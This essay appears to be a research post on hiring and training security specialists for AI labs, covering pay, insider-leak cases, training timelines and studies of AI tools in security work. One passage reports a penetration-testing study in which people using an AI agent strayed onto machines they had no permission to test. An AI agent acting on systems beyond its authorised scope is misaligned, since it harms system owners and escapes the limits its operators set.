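These jobs are for engineers, not executives. 虎嗅网 reports that top corporate security chiefs earn a total of $1 million to $4 million a year, including shares. It also reports that in early 2024 OpenAI offered $140,000 to $275,000 for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience. For its senior investigator post this year, OpenAI wanted at least eight years' experience and offered $230,400 to $500,000. OpenAI seems to have decided that it needed more experienced investigators and could afford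 them.

The labs have also hired many more people for counterintelligence. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Anthropic hired nine people in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. A former NSA director sits on OpenAI's board and a former CIA deputy director advises Anthropic, but neither role involves investigating alerts.

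The labs also seem to be taking security more seriously, even when it inconveniences people a company would normally try to please. Constantin, relaying a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building housing its Superintelligence Lab.

Even so, the labs can't get everyone they want. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent, said that AI companies had "snapped up a lot of security talent" but that demand for people with relevant experience exceeded supply. Falkenberg runs a risk-management company, so he has an interest in describing such people as scarce. When he spoke, OpenAI was still advertising for its senior investigator and Anthropic for a threat-intelligence engineer.

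Some advertisements have been up for a long time. In June 2026 an investor's job board marked OpenAI's infrastructure security post as more than six months old. Anthropic was advertising for a senior software security engineer in January and still was in November, at the same salary. That may mean nobody suitable applied, but Anthropic accepts applications continuously, so it could have hired several people through one advertisement.

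Figures for the size of the security teams and the number of unfilled posts would help. Anthropic's guide for applicants names its teams but doesn't give their sizes. The company plans to have four to six risk engineers under its head of security risk, but they are only a small part of its security staff. Revelio's figures cover people hired for one kind of work and leave out those who refused an offer or left.

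Karnofsky's expectation has therefore come partly true. The labs can probably now outbid most employers for an individual expert, but they are competing with one another for people who took decades to gain their experience. Neither higher salaries nor a community that trains newcomers can quickly produce more such people. However, it no longer makes much sense to argue that only people who care about the mission would accept a job at the labs.

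### When security costs money

Persistence is harder to buy. Security staff often have to ask for something that delays a product or annoys researchers, and ask again when refused. In the 80,000 Hours compilation, Bruce Schneier said that his security problems were "much more economic than technical". The technology often exists, but companies don't find it worthwhile to use. For instance, telephone companies could have filtered spam but had nothing to gain by doing so. The problem eased once a few companies handled most of the world's email and were large enough to benefit from solving it. By this account, a determined employee will achieve little if the work goes against the company's interests.

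A lab has mixed incentives to prevent the theft of a model, because it would suffer from a theft but wouldn't bear all the harm. Shares also give security staff mixed incentives, since they have a reason to protect the model that makes the shares valuable and a reason not to delay its release. Anthropic will match donations of shares, up to a quarter of an employee's grant, according to its guide. Even a security engineer who intends to give the money away may therefore want the share price to rise.

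High demand for security experts can make them more independent, whatever their beliefs. Karnofsky thought this demand would give them influence and credibility inside a company. A specialist with three other offers can refuse to approve a dangerous shortcut without worrying much about the consequences for their career. Someone who cares about catastrophic risk may be more willing to use that freedom, but may also be reluctant to leave the one employer where the work seems to matter.

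Leopold Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI shows how badly things can go for an employee who persists with a security concern. In early 2023, according to 虎嗅网, a hacker got into an OpenAI staff forum and stole details of the company's AI designs, but did not reach the systems that held or trained its models. OpenAI told its staff in April, but not the public or the police. Aschenbrenner, who wasn't on the security team, later wrote to the board that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign powers from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, saying he had leaked information, but he considered the decision political. Because they dispute the reason, it is hard to say how much the memo contributed to his firing, but his conviction gave him no power to change the company's defences.

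An employer could replace some of this persistence with authority, by letting its security chief block certain decisions or report directly to the board. 虎嗅网 quotes a security recruiter who said that security teams have no veto and that executives do what they want. The recruiter was talking about executives' risky private behaviour, but a security chief who can't stop a risky product launch has much the same problem. Karnofsky suggested that governments require minimum security from anyone training the most advanced models. An ordinary professional could then refuse a shortcut because it was illegal. Without that authority or a legal requirement, somebody has to keep raising unpopular points voluntarily, and this is probably where commitment adds most at a rich lab. The evidence for that is mainly common sense, since nobody in this debate has compared how committed and uncommitted security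 staff behave under pressure.

### Trust with secrets

Somebody who shares an organisation's mission is presumably harder to bribe, which matters because a security expert learns where the organisation is weak. But an applicant can easily fake enthusiasm. Anthropic lists being "passionate about AI safety and alignment" among the qualities it wants in a senior software security engineer, so a spy who read the advertisement would know what to say in the interview. Years of work alongside people in the field are harder to fake. They show that the applicant is who they claim to be, but they don't rule out an approach by a foreign intelligence service.

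Employers can also check employees and applicants directly. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it used strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Verkada's security chief, a former US assistant secretary of state, recommends that employers whose work affects national security also examine applicants' finances and social ties, use lie detectors where necessary, and repeat the financial checks after hiring. These checks might catch somebody with large debts or unexplained income, but they are much less likely to catch an employee who would give away secrets on principle.

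OpenAI believes it found such people in 2026, when it fired three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the alleged recipient was an outside AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The researchers denied wrongdoing. They said working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, while OpenAI called the case a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The three also accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety, according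 to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

None of them is known to have worked in security, and the public evidence doesn't settle who was right. If OpenAI was right, people who cared a great deal about AI safety broke its secrecy rules, possibly because they cared. If the researchers were right, a lab may treat committed staff as a danger for doing what it hired them to do. Either way, shared concern about AI risk did not produce trust between employer and employee. Security specialists from the same community may have friends at the organisations that want a lab's information, and would have access to far more of it than most researchers.

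That same autumn, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a listening device in a company conference room, and the Justice Department alleged that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers responded by calling for tighter limits on the sensitive information employees can reach. Such limits work whether an employee leaks for money, under threat or out of conviction, so the lab doesn't have to guess the motive.

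### Where money is short

Small non-profits can pay security specialists much less than AI labs can. The top salary for the 2023 security job on Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team was less than half the lowest salary Anthropic now advertises for an incident responder, and non-profits cannot offer shares. A specialist who could work at a lab but chooses a non-profit is in effect donating the difference every year. A funder could pay the difference instead, but might have to do so for each organisation that needs a specialist.

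METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do, cannot find enough people with the right skills, even though it can offer both a strong mission and a salary close to a lab's. It offers up to $503,000 a year and had about 35 staff in August, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that it could raise the funds it needed and that a lack of talent limited its growth. She was talking about researchers, not security staff.

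A non-profit with forty employees would probably do better to use the reader's consultancy than to hire a security specialist committed to its mission. An operations manager who already understands the mission could take responsibility for security and decide what most needs protecting. A consultant who works with several such groups could then turn those decisions into instructions for contractors, and check that the policies address the non-profit's own risks rather than lost sales.

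## How long training takes, and what AI does to junior security work

The best-documented programme for turning software engineers into security engineers took 18 months. Jason Clinton, who then led infrastructure security for Google's Chrome browser, described it to effective altruists in 2023. He had built a team of security specialists and good general engineers who were interested in security, and had trained the generalists on the job. The team focused on stopping persistent, well-resourced hacking groups and dishonest insiders, which is close to the work AI labs need.

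Clinton offered the first five months of the programme as an online book club, starting in April 2023. Members would read a book about how Google secures its systems, two chapters at a time, and discuss it for an hour every two weeks. With one to two hours of reading before each of about 11 meetings, the club would take 22 to 33 hours over 22 weeks. One reader couldn't see how this amounted to five months of training. Clinton explained that the club covered only the theory. Google's trainees had also done practical work and sat in on security reviews, and club members would have to practise on their own.

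The club was for people with roughly three years' experience engineering real systems, which excluded many of the community's newcomers. When a reader asked which parts would be too hard for a recent graduate, Clinton said all of them, because the discussion would move quickly from abstract ideas to working systems and how companies organise themselves.

Even the full programme produces working security engineers, not senior specialists. Clinton called it successful but didn't say how many people started or finished. Google can also choose from excellent engineers and have them work alongside experts, so a smaller employer might need more than 18 months to get the same result.

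### Training compared with recruiting

A rough calculation compares training newcomers with recruiting people who are already senior. Every figure except the 18 months of training is an assumption. If ten senior specialists each train two engineers for 18 months and 60% of the trainees finish, 12 engineers remain. Those 12 need five more years of practice to become senior, and half of them then join AI labs, so the labs gain six senior specialists after six and a half years. If somebody instead approaches 100 established experts and 6% accept a job, the labs gain six within months.

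The totals are equal only because of the chosen assumptions, so they don't show which approach finds more people. It is more useful to change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Senior hires at labs | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Training, as above | 6 | 6.5 years |
| Each senior trains four people | 12 | 6.5 years |
| Only 30% finish | 3 | 6.5 years |
| Only a quarter join labs | 3 | 6.5 years |
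| Three more years to seniority, not five | 6 | 4.5 years |
| Recruiting, as above | 6 | Months |
| Only 2% of experts accept | 2 | Months |

More trainers or better teaching can produce more specialists, but the first ones will be ready sooner only if the course or the years of practice get shorter. Recruiting depends almost entirely on how many experts accept job offers, and no lab has published that figure. Open Philanthropy's failed search is little help in estimating it because the job was so unusual.

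The assumed five more years may be too few. *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), a survey by the training company SANS and its certification arm, GIAC, counts people with 10 to 15 years' experience as senior and those with more than 15 as experts. By that standard, someone with six and a half years in security is mid-level. The labs are often less strict. OpenAI's hardware job, for example, asks for seven years or equivalent accomplishments. But a trainee who needs ten years in security to exercise senior judgment will take three and a half years longer than the calculation allows.

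"Within months" may be optimistic too. In the survey, 55% of organisations said they took at least six months on average to fill a senior post, and 38% took more than a year to fill an expert one. The labs may be quicker, since most of these organisations can't pay what Anthropic pays. But the labs want people who have faced state-backed attackers, and most senior security staff haven't.

Recruiting experts gives labs senior work much sooner than training people does, even if recruiting takes a year. Six experts who start in six months will together have done 39 years of senior work for the labs by the end of 2033, if none of them leaves. Six people who begin training now will have done about three. However, the trainees will have done useful junior and mid-level work in the meantime, and the six experts, if they don't join labs, will be protecting something else.

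Training is also easier to repeat than recruiting. After 18 months, the ten seniors can take on another group, and three successive groups would give the labs 18 specialists within ten years. A recruiter who goes back to the same 100 experts will find only people who have already refused. Teaching need not take much of a senior's time either. If each of the ten spends one day a week on it for 18 months, the total is three years of senior work, or half a year for each specialist the labs eventually gain. That could be worthwhile, especially if the trainers work outside the labs, as they did in Clinton's programme.

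### Will they be ready in time?

If the six and a half years are about right, they give these dates:

| Start | End of the 18 months | Senior | Time in security by March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019, when Zabel and Muehlhauser published their advice | End of 2020 | End of 2025 | Almost 9 years |
| April 2023, when the book club began | October 2024 | October 2029 | Almost 5 years |
| December 2026 | June 2028 | June 2033 | 15 months |

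These dates are for people who already had about three years of engineering experience. A graduate who starts work as an engineer this month and moves into security three years later would become senior in mid-2036.

OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). In September the company said it had already built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If OpenAI meets its goal, someone who starts security training now will still be on the 18-month course at that point. The book club's members will have some useful experience but will still be a year and a half short of seniority. Only the people who followed the 2019 advice promptly will be senior by then.

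OpenAI's date is a goal, and the company has a commercial interest in sounding confident. Over the six months to July, its agents needed human help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. And a system that can do AI research can't necessarily investigate a spy. But a lab with an automated researcher would have a model far more valuable to a thief than anything it holds today, so it would need its best security staff around then.

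Attackers may not wait until 2028 either. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by a group of companies, relays a June warning from the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that they expected the most advanced models to transform both attack and defence within months rather than years.

It can still make sense to start training now. Labs will presumably still have things worth stealing in 2033, and their current experts may have left. The bigger uncertainty for a newcomer is whether AI will by then have changed the job, or removed the junior posts where people learn it.

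### Are the junior jobs disappearing?

A newcomer can get five years of practice only if someone gives them a first job. The profession is known for its vacancies, but *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs* (Ross, 2025) concludes that nobody knows how large the worldwide shortage is. The paper lists estimates ranging from 2.8 million to 4.8 million people. Even an accurate global total would give little indication of how many jobs are open to beginners.

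In the SANS survey of 947 respondents, 27% said experts were the hardest level to recruit, 22% said senior staff, 23% said mid-level staff and only 4% said entry-level staff. Employers also hired beginners quickly, with 63% usually filling an entry-level post within three months. This fits the imbalance that 80,000 Hours and Chaver described.

SANS also found signs that AI is taking over the work beginners used to do. About half of the organisations said AI had reduced the time they spent on manual analysis. SANS reported reductions in security analyst roles at 32% of organisations, threat intelligence analyst roles at 26% and incident responder roles at 22%. But the chart with these figures describes roles whose tasks AI is changing, so the figures may not mean that the jobs have gone. Only 16% of organisations said AI had reduced their headcount. SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit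 entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026), which covered the survey's launch, noted that "reductions" could include hiring freezes and merged roles as well as layoffs.

SANS itself calls the disruption of the junior pipeline "an emerging hypothesis". It also sells training, so it has a commercial interest in how people read the survey. In *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), which announced the results, SANS's head of research urged the industry to stop counting vacancies and invest in the skills of existing staff. Employers who take that advice may buy SANS courses. This interest doesn't make the answers false, but it might lead SANS to ask about skills and emphasise the gaps.

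Job advertisements are a useful check because they record what employers did rather than what they thought. *The Bench You'll Need in Three Years Depends on Decisions You Make* (Saurabh, 2026) cites a figure from CyberSN, a company that tracks security jobs. Postings for security analysts, the most common starting point in the field, fell by roughly 25% between 2022 and 2024. Saurabh, who runs an AI security company, connects the fall with the automation of routine work.

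CyberSN's own totals make that explanation much weaker. If AI had mainly been replacing beginners, analyst postings should have fallen faster than the rest. Axios (2025) reported that all cybersecurity postings fell by 22% between 2022 and 2023 and by another 4% in 2024, a total of about 25%, which is about the same as the fall for analysts. Postings for cloud security engineers, who are rarely beginners, fell by 43%. According to SC Media, CyberSN blamed outsourcing as well as automation for the decline in analyst and engineering jobs.

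The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025), an annual study by researchers who don't sell security training, provides better evidence that beginners' job prospects were getting worse. The share of postings open to people with less than a year's experience fell from 25% in 2022 to 22% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. Postings for jobs mainly about security also fell by a third in 2024. Together, these figures imply that openings for beginners roughly halved that year. Meanwhile, about 6,000 graduates were entering the British security job market each year, along with some 2,500 people from certificate courses and private training and 600 apprentices.

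The British figures are more encouraging for people who move into security from another job, who made up 28% of recruits at security companies. People starting their careers made up only 15%. This supports Clinton's decision to train engineers rather than graduates.

But the British data stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents could do much investigation, so AI probably didn't cause most of the fall. Employers were also short of money. In ISC2's (2025) survey of 16,029 security professionals, 36% reported budget cuts and 24% reported layoffs. A manager who can afford only one new person will often choose someone who needs little supervision, whether or not the team uses AI.

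Since then the market has recovered, mostly for experienced people. Security postings in the G7 countries were 9.5% higher in the six months to March 2026 than a year earlier, according to Cisco. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* reports that postings with a senior title rose by 65%, while those with a junior title rose by 5.9%, after a slight fall in the previous half-year. Junior titles appear in only 0.7% of postings and senior ones in 6.7%, so these figures leave out most of the market. Analysts in security operations centres, who do much of the work that AI is automating, still accounted for 12% of all security postings.

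Security professionals are divided on whether AI is removing entry-level jobs or creating them. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 who use AI at work in May 2026, and 56% thought it had reduced the need for entry-level roles while 53% thought it was creating new ones, so some must have believed both. Employers may want fewer people to read alerts and more people to supervise the agents that read them. In a Cisco survey covered by Help Net Security, 49% of security leaders said hands-on experience with AI agents was among the hardest things to find in entry-level candidates. Newcomers can practise working with agents at home much more easily than they can practise incident response.

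### How much does AI help a beginner?

If AI lets beginners work at the level of experts, losing some junior jobs may matter less. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It studied 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders use reverse engineering to study malware, and a hardware specialist might use it on suspicious firmware.

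The researchers wrote two programs for the experiment. Each participant examined one with AI help and the other without, then explained in writing how to get at a secret file. Two researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 8, and the team divided each score by the minutes spent to get a rate of understanding. With AI, the novices' rate almost doubled, from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between that rate and the experts'. The experts, who averaged about six years' experience to the novices' two, gained very little from AI.

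On this measure, an AI assistant made up for about four years of practice. But the measure rewards speed, and an experiment with 24 people in each group could easily miss a real difference. The AI was best at recognising things that were already documented. It correctly named 85% of the functions that used standard, published methods, compared with 66% for people working alone. On the other functions it got 57% right and people got 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Malware written for a single target may contain little that anyone has published. The AI sometimes misled experts too, particularly when they were looking for vulnerabilities.

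The participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old. Today's models would almost certainly help more, but it is hard to guess who would benefit most. The models might now be good enough to help experts, or they might do the whole task and leave both groups with little to add.

Other studies tested AI on the everyday work of a security operations centre. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an assistant that suggests which background information analysts should look at when they check whether an alert is a real intrusion. Non-experts who used it classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time. In a few cases, analysts accepted a suggestion and made a worse decision than they would have alone.

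*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Microsoft of an agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by staff. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They also spent 53% more time on the malicious emails and didn't simply approve whatever the agent had called malicious. Microsoft was testing its own product, but the result suggests that analysts can use the time saved on harmless emails to study real attacks, which is probably better training than sorting harmless emails.

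AI can also investigate without an analyst. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent that detected 97.1% of real incidents and correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. According to the paper, tier-2 analysts, the more experienced people who take difficult alerts from beginners, typically detect 85% to 90% and dismiss 70% to 80%. The human figures are general estimates from working security centres, so the agent and the analysts weren't tested on the same cases. But if the comparison is roughly fair, AI is taking over some of the second job in a security career as well as the first.

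The agent still missed 14 of 475 real incidents, which would be an excellent record for most companies. But a lab can lose its weights in one theft, and a state-backed attacker will try hard to make a break-in look like one of the cases an agent misses. The agent also raised 85 false alarms, and somebody would have to recognise each one as false.

An experiment on attack rather than defence suggests that AI agents still need people's help. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours to break into identical test networks, with permission. They paired participants by experience and gave one person in each pair an AI agent. The people with AI found more genuine weaknesses on more machines, but the person with the highest score worked without it. When the same AI worked alone, it never gained a foothold on any internal machine. The people with AI also strayed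 much more often onto machines they had no permission to test. At a lab, a beginner who let an agent do this during an investigation could disrupt a training run or alert an intruder.

### A lost apprenticeship or a shorter one?

Many people in the industry worry most about the loss of practice. Today's incident responders learned to judge what an intruder might do next by checking thousands of alerts, most of them harmless. As Cisco puts it, "The layer AI automates first is the layer where judgment was learned." Kessel's *Why This is the Year Roles Start to Re-Platform* describes a collapsing apprenticeship model and argues that experienced people become more valuable as AI does more, because somebody has to recognise when the AI is wrong. Kessel has more than 20 years' experience in security, which may be why he values experience highly. But 89% of the professionals in ISC2's survey had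 seen AI recommendations lead to wrong outcomes at their organisations.

If Kessel is right, the shortage of senior security experts will get worse. Employers will save money now by hiring fewer beginners, and in the 2030s they will compete for a shrinking group of people who learned before AI did the junior work. The labs will probably win that competition because they pay more, but they will have fewer people to choose from.

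The experiments with novices support a more hopeful view. If a beginner with AI can already understand a program as quickly as an expert, some of the years before seniority may be unnecessary. The shortage of senior people would then be brief, either because newcomers reach that level sooner or because AI does much of the senior work. Cicero, the marketing chief of a security company, suggests in *Efficiency Today, Vulnerability Tomorrow* that junior analysts check and tune the AI agents that sort alerts instead of sorting alerts themselves. One problem with this proposal is that analysts who have never investigated an intrusion may not notice when an agent does it badly.

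The disagreement is about whether people learn judgment as well by checking an AI's work as by doing the work themselves. We can't tell from the experiments, because they measured how well people performed with AI, not what they had learned to do without it. To find out, researchers would have to train one group of beginners with AI and another without it, then test both a year or two later on cases where the AI is wrong.

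A large university's security operations centre has used AI alongside beginners. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a 14-month study there, in which researchers built an AI companion for analysts to use on live cases. The centre had 10 to 20 student analysts at a time, with two full-time analysts and two managers, or between 2.5 and five beginners for each permanent member of staff. That is more than the calculation above assumed, although the students were doing simpler work than Clinton's engineers. The students gathered evidence, decided whether each alert was harmless, and passed on the ones that weren't. They needed to know the university's own systems and habits as well as the written procedures.

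If AI cuts the five years of practice to two, someone who starts training this month could be senior in mid-2030 instead of mid-2033. If AI instead means only half of the 12 people who finish the course get a job where they can practise, the labs gain three senior specialists rather than six, and still wait until 2033.

Both things could happen in different jobs. Incident responders could lose the most practice, because AI already does much of their routine work, but they may also learn the most from it, because an agent can lay out the whole history of an intrusion for a beginner to study. Reverse engineering with AI could help a newcomer to hardware security make sense of firmware, but it can't replace experience handling a suspicious delivery of servers. These experiments offer little guidance on counterintelligence, because learning to interview a colleague who may be a spy has little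 in common with sorting alerts. An investigator will probably still need years of interviews.

Employers can also decide how much practice juniors still get. Saurabh advises them to keep at least one supervised junior post and pay for it with part of the savings from automation. A lab could go further and have juniors reach their own verdict on a sample of alerts before they see the agent's, then discuss the disagreements with a senior colleague. This would be slower than letting the agent handle everything and would take some of the senior colleague's time.

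## What became of the people who followed the advice

Anyone who took the 2019 advice straight away has now had more than seven years to become a senior specialist, which is long enough to ask whether the advice worked. It worked for someone if they reached a security job that mattered, did it better than the person the employer would probably have hired instead, and wouldn't have taken it without the advice. Counting the followers who ended up at AI labs isn't enough to establish this.

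Suppose an engineer reads Zabel and Muehlhauser's post, trains at Google and joins a lab in 2024. Hiring the engineer made the lab no safer if it could have hired someone equally good, and the post made no difference if the engineer was already planning that career. Public statements usually show where someone worked and sometimes why they went there, but almost never who else the employer could have hired.

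### Did the demand appear?

In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that organisations working on catastrophic risks wanted about 3 to 15 people with significant security expertise, mostly for AI. They thought demand would more likely than not pass 25 people within ten years. They also thought it at least "plausible" that demand would pass 75 if the leading AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

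The ten years end in mid-2029, but demand has probably passed 25 already. Jeffrey Ladish said in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that Anthropic's security team had grown to a few dozen people and was due to double soon. Revelio Labs counted 55 counterintelligence hires at Anthropic and OpenAI combined in 2026. Not all of these people are experts, and many would probably say their job is to protect a company, not to reduce catastrophic risk. But Zabel and Muehlhauser clearly had the security teams of AI projects in mind, so leaving those teams out would be odd. If everyone on them counts, demand has very probably passed 75 too.

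The forecast of 25 was therefore good, and perhaps too cautious. The forecast of 75 is harder to give credit for, because almost no outcome could disprove a claim that 75 was plausible. If demand had stopped at 30, Zabel and Muehlhauser could still have said it had been plausible.

Chaver's count is stricter, at about 120 contributors, equal to 40 to 60 full-time jobs, so the average contributor spends between a third and a half of a working week on the problem. Comparing her 40 to 60 with the forecasts doesn't establish that demand is between 25 and 75.

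However, Zabel and Muehlhauser forecast how many experts organisations would want, whether or not they could find them, while Chaver counted people who had already done some of the work. A lab with five vacancies and no suitable applicants adds five to the demand and nothing to Chaver's count. Ten academics who each spend a day a week verifying data centres add ten to her 120 and two to her full-time total, although nobody may have advertised a security post for them. Some of her contributors may not be security experts, and some may have moved on. She also left out biosecurity, which the 2019 forecasts included, and most of the routine security work at the labs, which makes up much of the demand.

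Even for a small team, the headcount depends on who is included. Ladish says he and Ben Mann were Anthropic's whole security team in 2022. But in an interview that spring, 80,000 Hours introduced Nova DasSarma as the systems architect responsible for information and computer security at Anthropic. Presumably DasSarma counted as infrastructure staff.

A correct forecast of demand also does not show that the community had to train its own experts. If the labs filled their new posts with ordinary professionals who had never heard of effective altruism, much of the argument for the career would be wrong even though the forecast was right. Somebody would have to look at who took the jobs to find out.

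### Four careers

The clearest sign that the advice changed someone's career is a comment under the 2019 post. A reader called Taymon wrote that the post had "caused me to apply" for a six-month internal rotation as a security engineer at Google, starting the following Tuesday. This was almost exactly what Zabel and Muehlhauser had recommended, since Taymon could learn from a security team at a major technology company and could presumably return to the old job if the rotation went badly. Another reader later asked where Taymon had ended up, but there is no answer under the post.

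Jeffrey Ladish did join a lab, Anthropic, but the 2019 post can't have brought him into security. Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked him for his comments on a draft, so people were already consulting him about the subject. He had also led security at the start-up Reserve. He left Anthropic in 2022 and went on to run Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do when misused.

He was probably somewhere between a newcomer and the kind of expert the labs advertise for today. In his 2024 talk he said he had some experience defending AI companies, "although much less than some people in this room". But his case fits Karnofsky's argument for joining early, because Anthropic was very young when he worked there, and without him it might have had one part-time security person instead of two.

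Ladish's later work shows that counting only current lab staff would miss some of the people who matter. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he guessed that most labs were between the second and third of RAND's five security levels. They could keep out most opportunistic criminals, but could not reliably stop a capable hacking group, and certainly not a leading state that badly wanted their models. He guessed that full protection would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and thought commercial incentives were too weak to make companies pay for it. He expected that states had already stolen important secrets from the labs.

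Ladish warned that he was describing Anthropic as an outsider by then. Still, an employee would have found it much harder to say these things in public. Nobody has tried to measure the effect of his criticism, but if it helped persuade a lab or a government to spend more on security, it could easily have done more good than another two years on Anthropic's team.

DasSarma came to Anthropic through a friend at Mila, a machine learning research institute. Someone at Anthropic mentioned to the friend that the company needed help with infrastructure, and the friend suggested DasSarma, who had been a system administrator for university research teams and a data engineer at several technology companies. DasSarma had also built a system that used machine learning models, running on computers around the world, to detect when arguments in online chats were about to escalate and alert a human moderator.

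DasSarma cared about AI safety before taking the job. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, DasSarma described reading in high school LessWrong, a forum long concerned with the dangers of AI, then drifting away from it and coming back to the subject after returning to the San Francisco Bay Area. DasSarma chose Anthropic believing that a shortage of infrastructure was holding safety researchers back. Commitment therefore seems to have influenced the choice of employer, but career advice plays no part in this account. DasSarma's example is better evidence for hiring good engineers who can take on security than for training newcomers.

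Jason Clinton had by far the most security experience of the four. When he announced his book club in early 2023, he had worked for 24 years, 11 of them in security, so he had entered the field well before Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote about it. According to OASIS (2025), a standards organisation whose board he stood for, he joined Anthropic in April 2023, the month the club was due to begin. Databricks, a data company that hosted him as a speaker, describes him as Anthropic's first chief information security officer.

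The community's advice could at most have affected where Clinton worked. He already gave to charity every year and followed discussions among effective altruists, so he must have known that they were short of security people. He had also guessed, in an online discussion, that someone who left a top technology company for a start-up, and came back when it failed two years later, would lose about $2 million over a career. A person who believes that needs a strong reason to leave Google. Clinton's reason may have been concern about AI, but Anthropic was also offering him the top security job at a promising company, which would attract many people without that concern.

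Ten months after Clinton arrived, the team had the few dozen members that Ladish described. Anthropic was growing quickly, and another security chief would have hired people too. The company's next choice gives some idea of who that might have been. Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* reports that Anthropic made Vitaly Gudanets its security chief and Clinton his deputy. Gudanets had held the same post at Netflix for nearly four years, after more than a decade at Google, where he rose to vice president of security engineering. His career looks like that of any very successful security executive.

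By the time Anthropic hired Gudanets, it could attract someone at least as senior as Clinton from the ordinary job market. It would probably have found this harder in April 2023, when it was smaller and much less famous. If Clinton's commitment made a difference, it was probably by bringing in an experienced leader more than two years earlier, when the company still had to decide how most of its systems would work.

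Taymon, who credited the advice, is the only one whose later career isn't public. The three known to have worked at a lab had relevant experience before they joined, and two of them worked in security before the advice existed.

### Looking for totals

Four careers can't show how often the advice worked. That would take figures for a whole group of people who tried to follow it, and there were several opportunities to collect those figures.

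Soon after the 2019 post, 80,000 Hours took names from people who were interested in the career or already had experience, and a Facebook group started that December. Someone also created a survey about what was keeping people out of security, and in particular whether money would help. Staff at Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours could see the answers. No results appear to have been published, and neither organisation seems to have reported what became of the people who left their names.

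It is also unclear what became of the people who joined Clinton's book club. Two readers asked under the announcement how the first round had gone, and got no reply there. In his talk, Ladish called it "a great reading group to train security engineers". He had seen the community's security work first-hand, so his praise is some evidence that the club was useful, but he didn't say how many people took part, finished the book or changed jobs. The club taught only theory, so it would be surprising if many members had become security engineers through it alone.

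In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that it knew of 142 people who had found a job or another opportunity through its job board in 2024. It thought the true number could be up to three times higher than recorded, because people report late or not at all. But the board also lists work on global health, climate change and animal welfare. The review breaks placements down by organisation, but this doesn't show whether someone who joined Anthropic works on security or policy.

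Figures from 80,000 Hours' headhunting service, which gives employers lists of promising candidates, come closer to showing whether its help made a difference. Since restarting in 2023, the service had carried out 491 searches, and 80,000 Hours had learned of 24 placements in which it believed the search had some effect, or about one for every 20 searches. Some of the 24 may well be security staff, because 80,000 Hours restarted the service partly in response to a growing number of important jobs, particularly in AI safety, policy and security. However, it didn't break down the total by role.

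A later survey of employers gives some evidence of the quality of applicants. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reports that the organisation surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 more placements from its job board. Among the 45 employers whose answers it could use, people from the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates, though the board was also sending these employers more weak candidates than in 2024. One would expect this in a field with many willing beginners and few experts, but the survey covered every kind of work on the board, not just security.

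80,000 Hours has good reasons for not publishing more. In *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising*, a discussion of the organisation's finances, a representative explained that it couldn't share much of its impact data because the data contained personal details or came from other people's analyses. The problem must be worse in security, since a person who investigates spies at an AI lab has an obvious reason not to appear in a careers organisation's success stories. But a total such as "nine people took security jobs at AI labs" wouldn't identify anyone.

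The fellowships are newer, and their published results mostly cover work other than security. In an advertisement for security fellows with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic said more than 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. This is consistent with the 35% or more who joined, since some people turn offers down, but neither figure separates out the security fellows.

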